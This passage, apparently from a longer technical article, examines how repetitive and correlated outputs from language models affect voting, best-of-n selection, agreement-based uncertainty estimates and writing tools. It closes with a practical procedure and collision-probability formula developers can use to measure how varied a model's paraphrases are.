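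Using different models or prompts does not necessarily make mistakes independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. *Model Capability Dominates* gave each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, but this did not make the mistakes independent. Rewording a prompt can produce more varied paraphrases, but it won't correct a misunderstanding that every version of the prompt triggers.

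Best-of-n selection, by contrast, needs only one good answer and a way to recognise it, but repeated answers still leave fewer candidates to choose from. If the scores of independent answers follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of two is only 0.56 above it. If 16 calls return only two different answers, they are worth no more than two independent answers but still cost as much as 16.

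A model that is less accurate on one attempt can therefore be the better choice for 16. On HumanEval, the Think model solved 88 per cent of the programming problems on a single attempt and the Instruct model solved 81 per cent. With 16 attempts per problem, Think solved 96 per cent at least once and Instruct solved 98 per cent. For such tasks, a developer should compare models at the number of attempts the application will make.

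### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Some systems estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times. If the answers agree, the system treats them as reliable, and if they differ, it may warn the user or ask a person. This method fails when a model gives the same answer every time, whether or not the answer is correct.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions at temperature 1. Grouping the answers by shared word pairs put all ten in one group on 40 per cent of the questions. Grouping them by sentence embeddings raised the share to 79 per cent. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made little difference, as 38 per cent of questions still had a single group of answers.

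Liu used AUROC to measure how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the questions with only one group of answers, agreement scores exactly 0.5 by definition, because every such question gets the same uncertainty estimate. Token entropy still varied between these questions and scored 0.60, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on.

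The problem is much worse in some models than in others. In a direct comparison, the answers all fell into a single group on 1 per cent of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5 per cent for the chat version. The share was 5.5 per cent for a small Llama 3.2 chat model and 0.5 per cent for a version of Tülu 3. A developer can't assume a method that worked with one chat model will work with another.

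A model's samples should also agree when it has learned the right answer, so the only way to tell knowledge from collapse is to compare agreement with accuracy on questions with known answers. If wrong answers are as unanimous as right ones, agreement is useless for that task and another signal may work better. On GSM8K, for example, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.72, and keeping only the half of answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84 to 93 per cent.

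### Writing tools

A writing assistant can give each user a good suggestion and still make users' texts more alike, so researchers have to compare texts from different people to detect this effect.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several controlled experiments in which people's work became more similar when they used a language model. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people became less diverse when the writers used an instruction-tuned model. Doshi and Hauser found that story ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that brainstorming with a model also made different users' ideas more similar, even though each user felt more productive.

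*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompts and sampling settings did not close the gap. But comparing essays by people with essays by a model doesn't show what happens when people edit a model's suggestions.

People who use a model with low variety don't always end up writing more alike. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no sign that students' essays became more alike when they had access to AI, even though the essays contained much more AI-generated text. Length, readability and lexical diversity also barely changed. The students may have supplied the variety themselves by asking for different things and editing the replies.

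The effect of involving people seems to depend on which stage of the writing they do. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues passed stories through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with either a person or a model at each stage. Stories produced entirely by models were rated more creative than those produced entirely by people, but were less diverse. Having a person write the plan made the stories more diverse without making them less creative, and the gain in diversity lasted through all the later stages. Having people do the revising also increased diversity, but made the stories less creative.

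This fits the finding that early choices restrict the rest of a text. A writing tool could therefore ask the user for a plan or an angle before it offers any text. If it has to suggest something first, it could generate a list of plans and show different plans to different users.

### When repetition is useful

Many applications need one dependable answer. Two customers who ask about the same refund should hear the same rule, and a translator should use one term for the same part throughout a manual. In these cases, extra randomness would add errors with no benefit, and losing the wrong answers that post-training removes does no harm.

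But a model that gives the same reply to identical requests can still change its answer when customers reword the question. Results from reworded benchmarks show that this can happen even without random sampling. A support team should test different wordings of the same question, not just repeat one.

Consistency does not guarantee quality either. Among the larger models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, more consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among the smaller ones the correlation was −0.51, because some of the least accurate models almost always gave the same answer.

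### A check for developers

A developer can find out in an afternoon whether repetition is a problem for a particular application. These steps are for short outputs such as paraphrases:

1. Send one typical request 100 times, with the same model, prompt and settings as the live application.
2. Discard answers that change the meaning or ignore the task, and note how many there were. Read some by hand, because automatic checks can accept bad paraphrases.
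3. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, count how often each wording occurs. The top share is the most common wording's share of the valid answers.
4. Group near-duplicates, for instance sentences that differ by no more than two words, and count again.
5. Repeat this for ten or twenty different source sentences, since some allow far more variation than others.

With 20 valid answers instead of 100, the margin of error on a top share of about 50 per cent grows from 10 to 22 percentage points. Twenty answers are enough to spot an extreme case but too few to compare two prompts.

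The number of different wordings can be misleading, so it helps to estimate the collision probability (the chance that two answers match) as well. If wording i occurs cᵢ times among m valid answers, the estimate is

C = Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (m(m − 1))

and 1/C is the effective number of wordings. Suppose 100 paraphrases of the airline sentence include one wording 54 times, two wordings 10 times each, one 6 times and 20 wordings once each. That makes 24 different wordings, but C is 0.31, so the effective number is only 3.2. If grouping the near-duplicates leaves three groups of 88, 9 and 3, the effective number drops to 1.3. Nearly all the apparent variety was in single words.

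The share of answers whose wording occurs only once also helps in deciding whether more calls are worthwhile. It is a rough estimate of the chance that the next call will return a new wording, which is 20 per cent in this example.

The results suggest what to try first:

| What the check shows | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Many answers change the meaning or ignore the task | A clearer prompt, before adding any randomness |
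| One wording is common, but others also appear | A list request, or a higher temperature with truncation |
| Every answer is the same | A list request or varied instructions, since temperature may do nothing |
| The words vary but the construction doesn't | Instructions about form, such as "begin with the airline" |
| Separate lists contain the same items | Earlier lists pasted into each new prompt |

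For longer texts, developers should compare openings and individual sentences instead of whole answers. For voting, they should compare final answers to questions with known solutions. If the wrong answers mostly match, a better model or a program that checks them will help more than extra attempts.

After any change, the developer should repeat the check on the same source sentences and count the bad answers again. Raising the effective number of wordings from 3 to 10 is a poor trade if the share of paraphrases with a changed meaning rises from 2 to 20 per cent. When the paraphrases are for data augmentation, the final test is whether the extra variety improves the classifier's accuracy by more than chance, which the developer can check by training the classifier several times on each set of paraphrases with different random seeds.
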